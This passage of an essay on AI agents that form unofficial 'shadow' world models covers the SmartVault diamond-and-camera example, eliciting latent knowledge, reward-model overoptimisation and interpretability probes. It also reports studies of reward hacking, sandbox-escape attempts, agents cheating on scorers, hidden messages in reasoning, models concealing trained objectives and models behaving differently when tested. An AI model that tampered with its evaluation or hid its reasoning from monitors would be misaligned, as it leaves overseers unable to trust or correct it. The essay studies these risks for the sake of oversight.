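The words in a scratchpad can also stop meaning what a reader expects. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in strange ways in its reasoning. A strange word might be a habit that has no function, an abbreviation with a stable meaning, or a word whose meaning depends on the task. A reader can learn a stable abbreviation from enough examples, but a word whose meaning varies is worse because a reader who has understood it once will be confident and sometimes wrong.

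GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 look like stable abbreviations. In one game, the model wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record an ordered plan for two coloured mechanisms. In another, it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize could work out what the notes meant by comparing them with the replays, and had seen similar behaviour in other models.

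That comparison was possible because the notes referred to things on a screen. It would be much harder with a note about a concept that people don't have. Even in the games, a filter that searched for forbidden words would have flagged little, since the notes consist mostly of numbers and a few plain verbs.

### Requiring official terms

A designer might still ask the agent to write its reasoning only in official terms. The delivery robot could then write in its scratchpad about routes, minutes and whether the door is open, but not about patterns across trips, because the frozen model has no variable for them.

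This rule would have no effect on the alternating door. After finding the door shut, the robot could write "Next trip: corridor", which is an honest plan in official words. The note also stores the one bit the robot needs, so the average trip still takes 3.5 minutes. More complicated patterns wouldn't require new words either. An accurate log of past trips, such as "open, shut, shut, open", uses only official terms, and a language model can pick up the pattern from its context without describing it. To prevent this, the designers would have to forbid records of the past as well, and the robot's trips would go back to taking 5 minutes.

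The rule would have more effect on long calculations about things that the official ontology leaves out. An agent that needed to reason in writing about patrols might do worse if it couldn't mention them. If the official vocabulary were rich enough, the agent could also describe the missing concept indirectly, much as AIXI-atomic described quantum physics with a computer made of classical atoms. In principle, a model could also convey information through text that looks ordinary.

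How the designers enforced the rule would matter too. A penalty during training would risk the result Google saw, where the official-looking text became a worse guide to what the agent was doing. A filter that rejected unofficial terms only while the agent was running would avoid that pressure, but a capable model might comply without changing how it solves the task. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist. If such a model wrote only in official terms, that would be weak evidence that it was using only the official world model.

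The rule would therefore mostly move a shadow model to where people can't read it. It could remove one only if the agent needed the forbidden words, could not rephrase the calculation, and had nowhere else to do it. Designers who want to know what an agent has learned would do better to let it name new concepts freely and ask it to define them in official terms where it can. The robot could define "last_door" as the state of the door on the previous trip. An agent with the diamond maker's ontology could not define a proton in official terms, but designers who found an undefined word in its files would at least learn where their ontology was incomplete.

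## The guarded vault and goals written in official variables

An agent with better predictions in its files or activations may choose differently even though nobody has changed its goal. The SmartVault, an imaginary building that Christiano and colleagues used to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, illustrates this. The building holds a diamond, and an AI system operates its locks, sensors and other machinery to keep thieves out.

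The system relies on a predictor, a trained network that takes recent camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage this model rates highest. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, can therefore get the highest rating. Some part of the predictor's computation must reflect the trick, or the predictor could not have predicted the footage.

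More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to get the missing information out of the predictor rather than depend on continually adding sensors to stay ahead of an AI system that searches for ways around them.

### A better forecast and a worse choice

Suppose the designers add a frozen official model to the vault and write the goal in one of its variables, "the camera shows the diamond". Each plan scores

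100 × (chance that the camera shows the diamond) − cost

Posting guards costs 10 and gives a 0.95 chance of producing the right picture, so it scores 85. Altering the camera costs 1, but the frozen model has no variable for the camera's wiring and gives this plan only a 0.60 chance, for a score of 59. An agent that plans with the frozen model therefore posts guards. An agent with a shadow model of the wiring correctly predicts a 0.99 chance, for a score of 98, so it alters the camera, and the diamond is probably gone.

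Both agents have the same goal, and "the camera shows the diamond" means the same thing to both. In the earlier cases, meanings changed: the diamond maker's goal came to refer to a universe outside a supposed simulation, and the classifiers' concepts took on new meanings. The vault agent's goal was faulty from the start, and an error in the frozen model hid the fault. Altering the camera beats posting guards whenever its predicted chance of success is above 0.86. An approved patch that made the official model accurate about wiring would therefore have led to the same theft.

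Renaming the variable to "the diamond is in the vault" would not help if the official model still computed the variable's value from the footage. Testing might not help either, because an agent that had not yet learned about the wiring would post guards in every test.

### Which model predicts and which one evaluates

A shadow model could supply the predictions, the evaluation or both. A third plan, reinforcing the floor at a cost of 5, shows the difference. The official model has no variable for tunnels and gives this plan a 0.70 chance of success, while the shadow model correctly gives it 0.98.

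Suppose also that when an unaltered camera shows a diamond, the diamond is always there, but when an altered camera shows one, it is there only 30% of the time. The official evaluation counts every picture of a diamond, while an evaluation that uses the shadow model counts only the pictures taken when the diamond is there.

| Predictions from | Evaluation from | Post guards | Alter the camera | Reinforce the floor | Choice |
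|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official model | Official model | 85 | 59 | 65 | Post guards |
| Shadow model | Official model | 85 | 98 | 93 | Alter the camera |
| Official model | Shadow model | 85 | 17 | 65 | Post guards |
| Shadow model | Shadow model | 85 | 29 | 93 | Reinforce the floor |

The last row shows each plan's true worth to the designers. The plan is worth 85 when the official model fills both roles, 29 when only the predictions are better, and 93 when both the predictions and the evaluation are better.

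The last row applies only if the shadow model's concept of a real diamond is the one the designers had in mind. If this is true with probability r, and the agent otherwise alters the camera, the designers expect about 93r + 29(1 − r), which is more than 85 only if r is above 7/8. With these invented numbers, they should keep the frozen model in both roles unless they are fairly sure that the shadow model's concept matches theirs.

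But they may not have that choice. The forum suggestion to freeze only the valuation puts the agent in the second row, unless someone can translate what the shadow model represents about the diamond into the official variable.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues call the part that would do this translation a reporter. It is a second output attached to the predictor, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

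To see how this could fail, they imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each position in space. The person's network is much simpler and has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator searches the predictor's positions for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match.
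- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

When the camera is working and the events are easy to follow, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so their training scores are equal. After the agent alters the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not.

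In the frozen vault, the human simulator is the official model's way of filling in the variable. An agent that uses it to evaluate plans stays in the second row of the table, whereas using the direct translator would move the agent to the last row.

### Attempts to make honesty win

One response is to collect harder examples. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that checked for every trick a person might think of would match the labels and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

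AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training assistants to explain it, so a network might predict how proteins fold long before anybody could say why. People could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for a diamond.

The other approach is to penalise some property of the bad reporter, such as its complexity. This might favour honesty, because the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large enough, translating from it is more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty no longer favours honesty.

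A cleverer penalty relies on the order in which the predictor works out events. It works out the theft before the resulting footage, so an honest reporter could answer earlier than a human simulator, which needs the footage. Christiano and colleagues also found a counterexample to this penalty, in which a robber alters the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is altered, people will certainly believe the diamond stayed, but whether it will be stolen is still unclear. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond or the belief is secure can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

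The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a different idea, which uses two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could differ because of some irrelevant detail, and a person who saw only the footage couldn't tell.

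These counterexamples show what training could produce, but not what it usually produces. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, and they thought it plausible that a simple reporter would be honest in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### When a better model serves the old goal

A shadow model can also help with the official goal. The delivery robot's memory of the door shortened its trips, as its designers wanted, because every route that saved official minutes also saved real ones. Better predictions do harm only when some available plan improves the official variable without improving what the designers meant it to represent. In the vault, the shadow model that lets the agent fool the camera also lets it recognize that thieves could tunnel through the floor.

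The optimistic case is stronger if concepts such as "diamond" are natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would form because of how the world is arranged. The designers' concept would then probably exist somewhere in the shadow model, and the goal could be attached to it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be available in another agent's model.

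They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

In the first, Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common. In the second, H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so either observation alone reveals Λ. Temperature is their standard example. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no information about the details of the other.

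If Λ is a natural latent and Bob's variable also accounts for everything the observations share, then Λ is a function of Bob's variable. This is because each observation reveals Λ, so Λ is part of what they share, and Bob's variable has to contain everything they share. No other kind of concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so a concept with this guarantee has to be readable from each observation alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

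We can apply this to a vault with two cameras, taking Alice's model as the official one and Bob's as the shadow model. While the cameras work, either one alone shows whether the diamond is there. If nothing else affects both pictures (the lighting might), the diamond's presence is a natural latent, and any shadow model that explains the footage must contain it in some form.

The guarantee does not cover camera tampering, which is where the designers need it most. It requires both models to make the same predictions about the observations, but the shadow model is dangerous because it gives the altered camera a 0.99 chance of showing the diamond when the official model gives 0.60. Tampering also breaks the second condition. Only 30% of the pictures from an altered camera have a real diamond behind them, so a picture leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a real diamond is there,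 close to the 1 bit of a coin toss.

A natural latent could even be a false picture instead of the diamond's location. If the agent feeds the same false picture to both cameras, either camera reveals that picture, and it accounts for everything they share. Ordinary footage can't distinguish "what the cameras are receiving" from "where the diamond is", so a concept that translated perfectly throughout training could mean either. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that it is the one the designers want.

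Some evidence supports the broader hope. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concept, and that researchers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. But Christiano and colleagues expected trouble mainly from "messy" mismatches, in which a network does part of its thinking in ways that match no human concept. They thought a clean mismatch, like the one between atoms and quantum fields, was unlikely. A capable agent probably has something close to our concept of a diamond, but that doesn't determine whether its goal refers to the diamond or to the picture.

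### What optimisation does to a fixed judge

Reward models offer the best-measured comparison. A reward model is a network that learns from people's judgements to score a language model's answers, and it serves as a fixed goal once developers freeze it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then either selected answers that a smaller model scored highly or trained a language model to produce them. As they optimized harder for the smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

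When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, so a reward model that helps in a small search can be useless in a much larger one.

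Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise against. Larger language models did not overoptimise more than smaller ones, which counts against the idea that ability alone leads to exploitation. But these models only wrote single answers to be scored. An agent with a shadow model can predict which tricks will work before trying any, so it gets the effect of a much larger search.

Later experiments concern agents that can interfere with their own scoring. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety work. Telling it during training that such cheating was allowed greatly reduced the deception and sabotage. So what a model learns from exploiting a fixed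 check depends partly on how its instructions describe the exploit.

ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. To test how such environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward function. Rewriting the reward function is the closest match to altering the vault's camera. Before the training, the model had not behaved this way to a similar degree.

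Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes what appears to be the same model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus". It was no worse than the ordinary version on tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. But it would do things it normally refused to do if a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether something was grading it, which designers would probably not include among their official variables.

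The newest results give more reason for optimism. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counts as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

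An agent can evidently be very good at prediction and still rarely interfere with the scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates vary with the test. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Some cheating may also go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

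TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, since agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

None of these agents had a frozen world model or a goal written in its variables, so I would be wary of expecting the same low rates from an agent that did. Astra presumably leaves scorers alone because its training discouraged cheating, and nothing makes it choose whichever action scores highest. The vault's agent does choose that way, and altering the camera is its highest-scoring plan. Designers could give it similar restraint, but they would then be relying on what it learned in training as well as on the official goal.

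### An overseer who misses nothing

An evaluation can't allow for a trick that it has no information about. In *Towards Formalizing Universality* (2019), Christiano proposed a standard for an overseer who would never be in that position. The overseer is universal with respect to a system if, on any question, somebody who learned both the overseer's answer and the system's own belief would stay with the overseer's answer. If o is the overseer's estimate of some quantity X and s is the system's, then

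E[X | o, s] = o

where the left side is the expected value of X for somebody who knows both estimates.

An overseer who watches the altered camera might put the chance that the diamond is safe at 0.95, while the shadow model's information supports 0.30. Anyone who learned both numbers, and how each came about, would accept 0.30, so this overseer fails the standard. If thieves had fooled the shadow model as well, an overseer who made the same mistake would pass, because the standard doesn't require the overseer to be right.

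There is no agreed way to say what a neural network believes, so Christiano wanted the condition to hold for every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the system. This makes the condition very demanding, because it covers even facts the system could never put into words, as long as they improve its predictions.

An overseer limited to the official variables can't meet this standard if there is a shadow model, because the shadow model's information would change the overseer's answer to at least one question. The overseer also has to be able to read the shadow model. Christiano hoped people could do this with AI assistants that break hard questions into easier ones, but the objection about explaining protein folding applies here too.

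Christiano and colleagues think a much narrower standard may be enough for safety. The overseer would need true answers only to plain questions about familiar things, and mainly to the question of why things look normal. Suppose an AI system models the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks it whether a chair is the one that was there a minute ago. It should say yes if the chair has stayed there, and no if somebody has swapped it for a lookalike. It wouldn't have to explain the fields or how the swap worked.

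They also sketch a goal that uses only answers of this kind. A person today compares possible versions of themselves tomorrow, asks whether each is really the same person and has been safe and fed, and picks one to make the next choice. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on, so that people who have had more time to think settle the harder questions about value. The official variables could then stay few and familiar. This depends on each person choosing sensibly and on nobody manipulating them in ways that look normal from outside.

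## How an unofficial model could be detected

Designers can't read an unofficial model, or translate it into official terms, until they know the agent has one. They could check whether the agent performs better than it could using only the official variables, probe its activations, see how it generalises from a few examples, or remove stored information and measure how much its performance drops. All four tests are harder when the unofficial model contains something the designers have never thought of.

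### Scores that the official variables can't explain

At the alternating door, a robot whose official variables are the same before every trip can't average less than 5 minutes using only those variables. A robot that averages 3.5 minutes must be getting information from somewhere else. More generally, designers would calculate the best real score any policy could get from the official variables alone, then check whether the agent beats it by more than luck would explain.

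Luck matters more when the pattern is weak. If the door changes state between trips with probability 0.7, remembering its state only cuts the average trip from 5 minutes to 4.7. Trips through the corridor take either 2 minutes or 10, so this advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 270 trips.

A bigger difficulty is that the best real score depends on how the world works, and designers who knew that would have put it in the official model. They could use the official model's estimate of the best score instead, but this can raise a false alarm. Suppose the door is really open on 80% of trips, with no pattern from trip to trip, while the official model gives it a ½ chance of being open. The corridor then takes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 minutes on average. A robot trained on real trips would learn to take the corridor every time, and would beat the official best of 5 minutes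 without keeping track of anything.

Designers could instead train a second agent on real trips, give it only the official variables, and use its score as the limit. But if the second agent's training went badly, the main agent might beat it just by being better trained. If the second agent discovered the lamp trick, it would also average 3.5 minutes, and the designers wouldn't notice the main agent's memory.

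Ordinary records partly solve this problem. If an agent uses only the official variables, its choices can't track an event that those variables don't predict, unless the choices themselves affect the event. Suppose the records show that the door was open on all 20 trips when the robot took the corridor and shut on all 20 when it took the detour. The robot almost certainly had information about the door. Without it, a door that was open 80% of the time at random would be open about as often on detours as on corridor trips. Nobody needs to know the door's true rule to make this comparison, but somebody must have recorded whether the door was open and thought to compare that with the route.

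The vault's agent could cause harm on its first attempt, so designers couldn't wait for averages over many attempts. They could instead flag any plan that the official model ranks below another available plan. That model scores altering the camera at 59 and posting guards at 85, so a choice to alter the camera would be flagged before the agent acted. But the flag would also stop the agent from reinforcing the floor, which was the best plan, and it can't show whether an unusual choice comes from better information, a mistake or a different goal.

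### Reading activations with probes

A surprisingly good score doesn't show where the agent keeps its information. Researchers usually use a probe to look for it in the activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a very simple one, in which a researcher averages a model's activations over many contexts involving cats and treats the result as a direction. The further new activations point in that direction, the more likely the context is to involve cats. To look for the robot's memory, a researcher would label each trip by whether the door had been open on the previous one, then train a probe to predict the label from the activations at the start of the trip.

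The best-known example involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations, but the simplest kind, linear probes, did poorly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of "black" and "white".

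The network predicts moves for both players, so a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "the opponent's" on the next. To recover its colour, a probe has to compute the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The network represented the board clearly, but in terms of "mine" and "the opponent's" rather than the black and white that the researchers first tried.

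A probe can also seem to find information in a network when the probe has learned that information itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. For example, a researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it is powerful enough to memorise labels, and its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

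To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe read a different disc on a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Researchers also need to try random edits of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent, because a large enough edit can alter behaviour regardless of what it represents.

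Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes may be able to read several different versions of the world's state from the same activations. A successful probe doesn't show which version the network relies on.

### What a network learns from a few examples

Vafa and colleagues test how a network learns. The assumptions a network makes when it has little data are called its inductive bias, and they should reflect its model of the world. A person who understands that a door can be open or shut needs very few examples to learn that a green light means "open". The researchers choose a possible world model and invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state in that model. They train a separate copy of the network on each task, then compare the copies' answers on new inputs.

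If the network has learned the proposed world model, two inputs that lead to the same state should get the same answer, whatever the task. Inputs that lead to different states should often get different answers. Both tests are needed because a network that gave every input the same answer would pass the first perfectly and fail the second.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to learn new tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But it generalised badly on these tasks, often treating similar states differently and different states alike.

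The researchers also trained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, then used a search program to find a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time, so the search method didn't cause the earlier failures.

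The table gives scores for two simpler worlds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. In the first world, something moves left or right along a line of five positions.

| Network | World | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), trained on moves | Line | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | Line | 0.48 | 0.68 |
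| Transformer, trained on moves | Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not trained on moves | Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

By these measures, learning to play legal Othello moves didn't make the transformer better at using the board in new tasks. This seems to conflict with the Othello probe results, but Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When one network learned to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it drew still had the right legal moves. It had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

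A robot trained only to choose routes might represent a shut door and a cleaner's cart the same way in its memory if both required the same detour. A probe for "the door will be shut" would then sometimes give the wrong answer.

A network that fails this test for one world model may still have a shadow model. The planet network's rough rules would be very useful to an agent that only had to aim a telescope. In the vault, rough rules about wiring could be enough to fool the camera, even if none of them corresponded to a diamond. After a failed test, though, designers have reason not to expect a tidy concept to connect the goal to. The test also requires training many copies of the network, although with a language model the testers can put the small tasks in its context instead.

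### Taking information away

In a removal test, the tester deletes something the agent might be relying on and measures how much worse the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot keeps the door's last state in a file, and its context contains a report from the last trip. If the robot finds neither, it takes the detour.

| What the tester removes | Average minutes per trip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 |
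| The file | 3.5 |
| The report in the context | 3.5 |
| Both | 5 |

If a robot stores the same information in two places, a tester who removed one copy at a time would conclude that the robot didn't need either. With four places to store information, there are 16 combinations to try, including removing nothing. The tester also has to stop the robot from restoring what was removed.

The result depends on what replaces the missing information. If the tester always overwrites the stored bit with "open", the robot always takes the detour and averages 5 minutes a trip. If the tester always overwrites it with "shut", the robot always takes the corridor and averages 6. Random values give an average of 5.5. Only the test with "open" gives the value of the information, 1.5 minutes a trip, because always taking the detour is the best the robot could do without it. The other two results also include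 time lost by misleading the robot.

Removal can also damage things unrelated to a shadow model. Clearing the robot's whole context would delete the delivery address along with the door report, and the robot would do badly without the address. A better test would replace only the report with other text of the same length. For activations, the equivalent precaution is to compare deleting chosen directions with deleting random ones, as Ransome did with the word grids.

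Wiping the activations or the context does not change the weights. A robot that learned in training that doors alternate will therefore need only one trip after a wipe to relearn a door's current state. If performance drops sharply after a wipe but recovers after one trip, that is a sign that the agent has kept a general rule and lost only the latest facts.

### Variables with no official name

Probes need labels, and the labels come from people who already have a concept in mind. Inductive-bias tests likewise need someone to propose a world model first. The Othello researchers knew to look for the board state, but the designers of a frozen ontology may not know which unofficial variables to look for. If they test only for official variables and a few obvious additions, they could get excellent results from every probe and still miss the variable that matters.

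In principle, designers could find a shadow variable without first knowing what it tracks. They could collect moments when the official variables all had the same values, look for internal units whose values differed, and change each of those units to see whether the agent acted differently. For the robot, this might turn up a unit that was on before 20 trips and off before the other 20. Switching it would send the robot the wrong way. The designers would then know that the unit was tracking something, and could work out later what it was.

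The number of units makes an unofficial model hard to detect. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, so a check that wrongly flagged one neuron in 1,000 would produce about 300 false alarms. Information may also be in a combination of neurons, and GPT-2 XL has 47 billion pairs alone.

Researchers have tried to break activations into more meaningful parts with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models then look at what activates each unit and name it. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were getting different units from the same model. A unit that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

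Recent work suggests that the original neurons may be easier to understand than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. He estimated that roughly 90% do in the model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*). Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

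Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. The mixture looked arbitrary until he noticed that the neuron also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He concluded that it detects pointy things. As with the Othello labels, finding the right description made the neuron's responses understandable.

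This makes an unlabelled search more promising, because a shadow variable may well have one or two dedicated neurons. But the estimates leave out some neurons, and an auditor can't assume that the important one is among the 90%. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointy objects could mean something different in combination with another neuron. It is also unclear how well the approach works on the largest models.

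A different approach turns the activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing the words just before or after the activations. A tester can ask an open question, such as what is happening in the text, without training a new probe for each concept.

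The tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another test, where a model followed hidden instructions in a code, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method scored 52%. The oracles could sometimes recover facts that were only in a model's weights, but most oracles got 14% right on a test about invented people.

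An oracle may also give a fluent wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guessed, because they had not trained it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also cites a finding that, for language models in general, the confidence a model states in writing barely predicts whether its answer is correct. Taking several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree reduces errors.

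Something may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that are present in the activations and concepts that an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, listed in the Transformer Circuits Thread for May 2026, goes further by training Claude to translate its internal state into language without labelled examples. An autoencoder learns by compressing its input and then rebuilding it, so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the internal state. In principle, the text could do this in a private code that only looks like ordinary English, as probably happened with the grid entries in the 2019 game with apples and fires.

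English has far more words than any official model, so an oracle could easily describe the robot's memory as "the door was shut last time", even though the frozen ontology has no such variable. If no person had thought of protons, the oracle could only describe something like the diamond maker's proton roughly, for example as "a part of an atom". The designers could still learn from this that atoms might have parts.

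### Blind audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers test how well these methods work together by giving a model a secret and asking people who don't know the secret to investigate the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

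People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and trained them not to confess. The investigator had 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool. In each attempt, it could question the model at length and use the tool, then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

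With conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write varied openings for documents, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models easiest to audit, but made the results slightly worse for the models most strongly trained not to confess.

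The investigator often had the right evidence and didn't recognise it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed units related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases a tool helped a great deal. For one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without either tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

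A shadow model would probably be harder to find than these secrets in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours that they could describe in a short English sentence, and their narrow training may have left unusually clear traces. A shadow model that develops during ordinary work might be spread more widely, and nobody would have a known answer to check guesses against. But the agent's designers could compare its behaviour with a known official model. Looking for an unexplained difference is easier than searching through everything a language model might be inclined to do.

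### Agents that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the agent behaving the same way during a test as it does at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. One concern is that models may behave differently when they think somebody is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

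A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same way regardless). Anthropic had a model with interpretability tools look for signs of awareness inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the signs appeared to be connected with a real choice, but cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

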